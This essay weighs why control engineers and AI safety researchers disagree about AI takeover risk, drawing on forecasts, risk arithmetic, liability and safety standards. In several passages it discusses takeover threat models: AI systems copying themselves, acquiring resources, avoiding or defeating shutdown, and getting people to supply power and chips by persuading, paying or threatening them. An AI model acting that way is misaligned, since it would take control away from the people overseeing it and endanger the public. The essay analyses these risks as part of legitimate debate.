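The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would close the gap in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024). It brought together 22 people, about half of them worried AI experts and the rest sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. Long discussions changed neither group's views much. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The researchers then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators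 would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected even that answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

### A takeover within three years

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him saying in the opening that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, had a similar message.

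Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for the coming year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds a figure for three years, on the condition that AI labs fail to take proactive steps. A constant 10% a year would add up to only

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

For the total to reach 50%, the risk must be about 25% in each of the second and third years. This is a rough reading because the two estimates may not share the same conditions, but Christiano evidently expects the danger to grow quickly.

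This growth comes from AI's contribution to AI research. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He thinks such a system could be beyond people's control even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

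In the same week as the lectures, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation with a very different outlook. They too call advanced AI transformative, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it affects society. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome these human and organisational limits and remake society. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

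None of these four is a control engineer, so the disagreement about takeover exists within computer science as well as between the two communities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research.

### How fast things can change

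Anyone who has installed a production line has a reason to side with Kapoor and colleagues. Suppose a new line takes 24 months, of which 6 are design work and 18 are tooling, certification and training. If AI makes the design work 30 times faster, the line still takes 18.2 months. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

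$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

For the production line, $p = 0.25$ and $k = 30$ give $S \approx 1.3$. If 90% of the work in AI research is writing code and analysing results, and that work also becomes 30 times faster, then $S \approx 7.7$. The percentages are invented, and AI researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. But under the same formula, an engineer can be right about factories and Christiano can be right about AI laboratories.

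Some of the best-known evidence for slow change comes from factories. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), where he reported seeing factory computers still running a 1990 version of Windows.

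It is less clear whether these delays would also slow a takeover. A factory owner waits for certification because the law requires it and a mistake would be expensive, but an AI system breaking into computers wouldn't wait for approval. It would still need electricity, chips and repairs, most of which people provide today. Slow adoption of robots therefore offers some protection, as long as the system can't get people to do this work by persuading, paying or threatening them.

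The disagreement about pace among AI researchers is well documented. Engineers may expect slower progress because they work in factories, but this is a conjecture, made plausible by how few industrial agents have left the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues' study suggests that pace matters less than it seems to. Different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the gap between the study's two groups, while longer-term expectations explained much more.

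### Learning from accidents

In a June 2019 column, Bob Bitmead, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, wrote that he could remember only one recent control story in the *New York Times*. It was about the October 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The plane's software had repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A second plane of the same model crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Authorities around the world then grounded the model, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

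That was terrible for the victims, but engineers routinely learn this way. *Coping with Machines*, a president's message from Technology and Society (2017), similarly begins its serious examples with a $327 million Mars probe lost in 1999 because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units. Engineers investigate a failure and make the next design safer, but nobody could do this after a takeover from which people couldn't recover.

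Accident records also settle arguments. Suppose one engineer thinks a type of furnace overheats once in 10 years and another thinks once in 100. In a company with 50 of them, the first expects five overheatings a year and the second expects one every two years, so they should agree fairly soon. Now suppose somebody gives equal weight to Christiano's 50% over three years and to a theory on which a takeover is practically impossible. If three years pass without a takeover, the weight on Christiano's figure falls only to

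$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Even a forecast this bold would survive the absence of the event it warns about.

Engineers sometimes analyse disasters that have never happened. In 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting down. The study had no records of such accidents in large commercial reactors, but it had records for the pumps, valves and operators whose failures could combine to cause one. An AI takeover is harder to analyse because there are few records even of its individual steps.

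Seth Baum (2024) uses a different method for language models, listing the characteristics an AI system may need for a takeover and checking which of them existing models had. He concluded that those models fell well short. An engineer would recognise this as watching for precursors and would repeat the check for each new generation of models.

Engineers' habit of reasoning from past accidents is well documented. This habit might make them underrate unprecedented dangers, but that is conjecture, and Lipták is a counterexample. One contributor to the South African automation site instrumentation.co.za wrote that AI might bring catastrophe, but that mankind has so far somehow navigated such paths wisely. The contributor is arguing from the absence of past catastrophe, but any generation able to make that argument must have survived until then.

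### One factory or ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 factories each use a scheduling agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fault that stops production for a week. If the faults are independent, about ten factories stop each year, and insurers can easily cover the loss. If all the factories use the same model and the fault is a flaw that affects every copy at once, the average is still ten factories a year, but nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 10,000 stop together in the remaining year.

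An engineer who examines one factory finds a risk of 1 in 1,000 in both cases and may reasonably accept it. Only someone who looks at all the factories together would see the difference, and that is rarely any engineer's job. Functional safety standards address what a machine could do to the people near it, while AI safety researchers usually start with what could happen to society.

Some people in industry also worry about dangers beyond the factory. Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?* that AI tools quickly improve workers' performance but also encourage them to let AI do their thinking. The metal-parts factory's planners lost their skill in the same way. Control theorists have also written a road map about society-scale problems. The difference in scope is therefore documented in the standards and in what engineers are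 hired to do, but there is no direct evidence that it changes which dangers they believe in.

### Liability and certification

The law gives companies a reason to concentrate on harms of a certain size. Suppose the metal-parts company is worth €50 million. A 1% chance of an accident that costs €1 million in compensation is an expected loss of €10,000, so a sensor that prevents it for €5,000 is a good investment. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the company's AI system contributes to a disaster costing the world €10 trillion. The expected harm is €10 million, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

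$$10^{-6} \times €50 \text{ million} = €50.$$

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it too little incentive to prevent harms larger than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It applies to both AI companies and factories, yet many people who work for AI companies warn about catastrophe. So liability may affect which harms a company pays its engineers to prevent without much affecting what the engineers believe.

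Professional norms may matter more for what engineers say. The US National Society of Professional Engineers allows its members to give public technical opinions that are "founded upon knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject matter". Lipták began his 2016 column by admitting that he was breaking with tradition, because engineering articles normally present material the author is fairly sure of. An engineer who privately fears an AI takeover may therefore publish nothing about it, while Alignment Forum posts often consist of speculation that the author labels as such.

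The norm is documented, but the number of worried engineers who stay quiet because of it is unknown. An anonymous survey using Grace and colleagues' questions would be a cheap way to find out.

### Money and careers

A more immediate worry for control researchers is that AI could replace their methods. Miroslav Krstic spoke of "obsolescence anxiety in the face of machine learning" in his 2023 Bode Lecture, one of the field's main honours, according to the lecture's abstract (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2023). *Machine Learning for Control* (Sepulchre, 2024) explains that his remedy was to combine machine learning with control designs that come with proofs. Bitmead's 2019 column reports that several of the society's fellows had urged the society to do more to promote the field.

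These concerns give control researchers a reason to describe AI's dangers as ones their tools can deal with, such as a robot that leaves its safe set, but the description may still be correct.

AI safety researchers have the opposite incentive. Many depend on funders who are concerned about catastrophic risk, and a researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible would have trouble justifying another grant. The field also attracts people who are already worried. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 AI researchers think the risk is high, and 20% of them go into safety research, compared with 1% of the others. The safety field then has 200 worried members and 90 others, so 69% of the field is worried, compared with 10% of AI researchers overall, without anyone having changed their mind.

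Incentives don't explain everything, however. Most respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were not safety researchers, and their careers benefit from enthusiasm about AI, yet their median answer was still at least 5%. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Critics sometimes say that talk of catastrophe makes AI companies' products seem powerful, but the companies also have an interest in reassuring regulators. Since incentives could explain either alarming or reassuring statements, citing them explains little. The incentives on both sides are documented, but their effect on anyone's beliefs is conjecture.

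### Who reads whom

The sources engineers cite suggest that the warnings reached them through public figures and the internet rather than through safety research. Lipták's 2016 column relies on Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, not on any safety researcher. Bacidore's column is about an internet thought experiment that few safety researchers take seriously. An engineer who knew AI safety only from such sources could easily conclude that it has no technical content.

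Training may also keep the fields apart. The University of Sheffield's *Bridging the Gap* summarises an article that calls for engineers who are "bilingual" in control and AI, and for university programmes that combine the two. This suggests that most graduates do not already know both.

No published citation analysis seems to compare control engineering with AI safety, so the claim that the two fields don't cite each other is a conjecture. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied a neighbouring pair, AI safety and AI ethics. It examined 6,442 papers from machine learning and language conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Control engineering and AI safety could be even more separate because, unlike that pair, they mostly don't share conferences, although researchers such as Bajcsy and Fisac work in both.

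In testimony to the US Senate, reproduced in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell describes the usual approach to AI as building machines that pursue objectives and then giving them objectives. He says the same general plan applies in control theory. His well-known argument that a capable machine with a wrong objective is dangerous is therefore also about the work of control engineers, but few of them are likely to read Senate testimony on AI.

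But more reading alone may not produce agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants spent a long time on one another's arguments, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. The researchers found moderate evidence against the explanation that the groups simply misunderstood each other.

### Sorting the disagreements

Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the words "AI" and "normal". Dixon counts any program as AI if nobody can tell whether it or a really smart operator is controlling the process. In Control Global's *AI's impact will depend on how we control it*, Lipták treats a thermostat and the mechanism that refills a toilet tank as early examples of delegated intelligence. Anyone who uses "AI" this broadly will find it odd to hear that AI might take over the world. "Normal", by contrast, can make a claim sound too mild. Narayanan and Kapoor count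 electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both changed the world. Replacing the word with a description usually settles such disputes. For example, two people can ask whether a system that outperforms every expert at research would be hard to stop.

Most of what remains is about facts. A takeover requires an AI system that is capable enough ($C$), that pursues goals people didn't intend ($G$), and that people fail to stop ($F$):

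$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(C) \times P(G \mid C) \times P(F \mid C, G).$$

Suppose a safety researcher estimates the probabilities of these three steps at 50%, 50% and 40% for the next few decades, and an engineer puts each at 10%. Multiplying the three gives an overall probability of 10% for the researcher and 0.1% for the engineer. Their estimates for any one step differ by at most a factor of five, but their conclusions differ by a factor of 100.

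Writing the steps out also shows which evidence could help. Experiments on reward-seeking are relevant to the second step. Engineers know a lot about the third step, including how often independent shutdown systems fail, but their figures come from machines that don't resist being shut down. Their 10% would be too low if a system capable enough for the first step were also good at defeating shutdown.

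People who agreed on all three numbers could still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Engineers have a long-standing way of deciding which risks are acceptable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial activity shouldn't expose any member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year. It treats risks below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, companies must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

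The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If we spread that chance evenly over 76 years and assume a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of death is about 1 in 63,000 per year, which is 16 times the level the regulator calls broadly acceptable. By this standard, an AI company would have to look for ways to reduce the risk even if the sceptics were right. Christiano's estimate of 10% for the coming year is 1,000 times the regulator's upper limit.

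The standard was meant for chemical plants and railways, and it doesn't settle how much risk reduction is worth the drawbacks. Slowing AI down, for example, might delay a medicine that somebody needs this year. A catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing. People disagree about whether that makes it worse than the deaths alone, and the regulator's limits don't take those generations into account.
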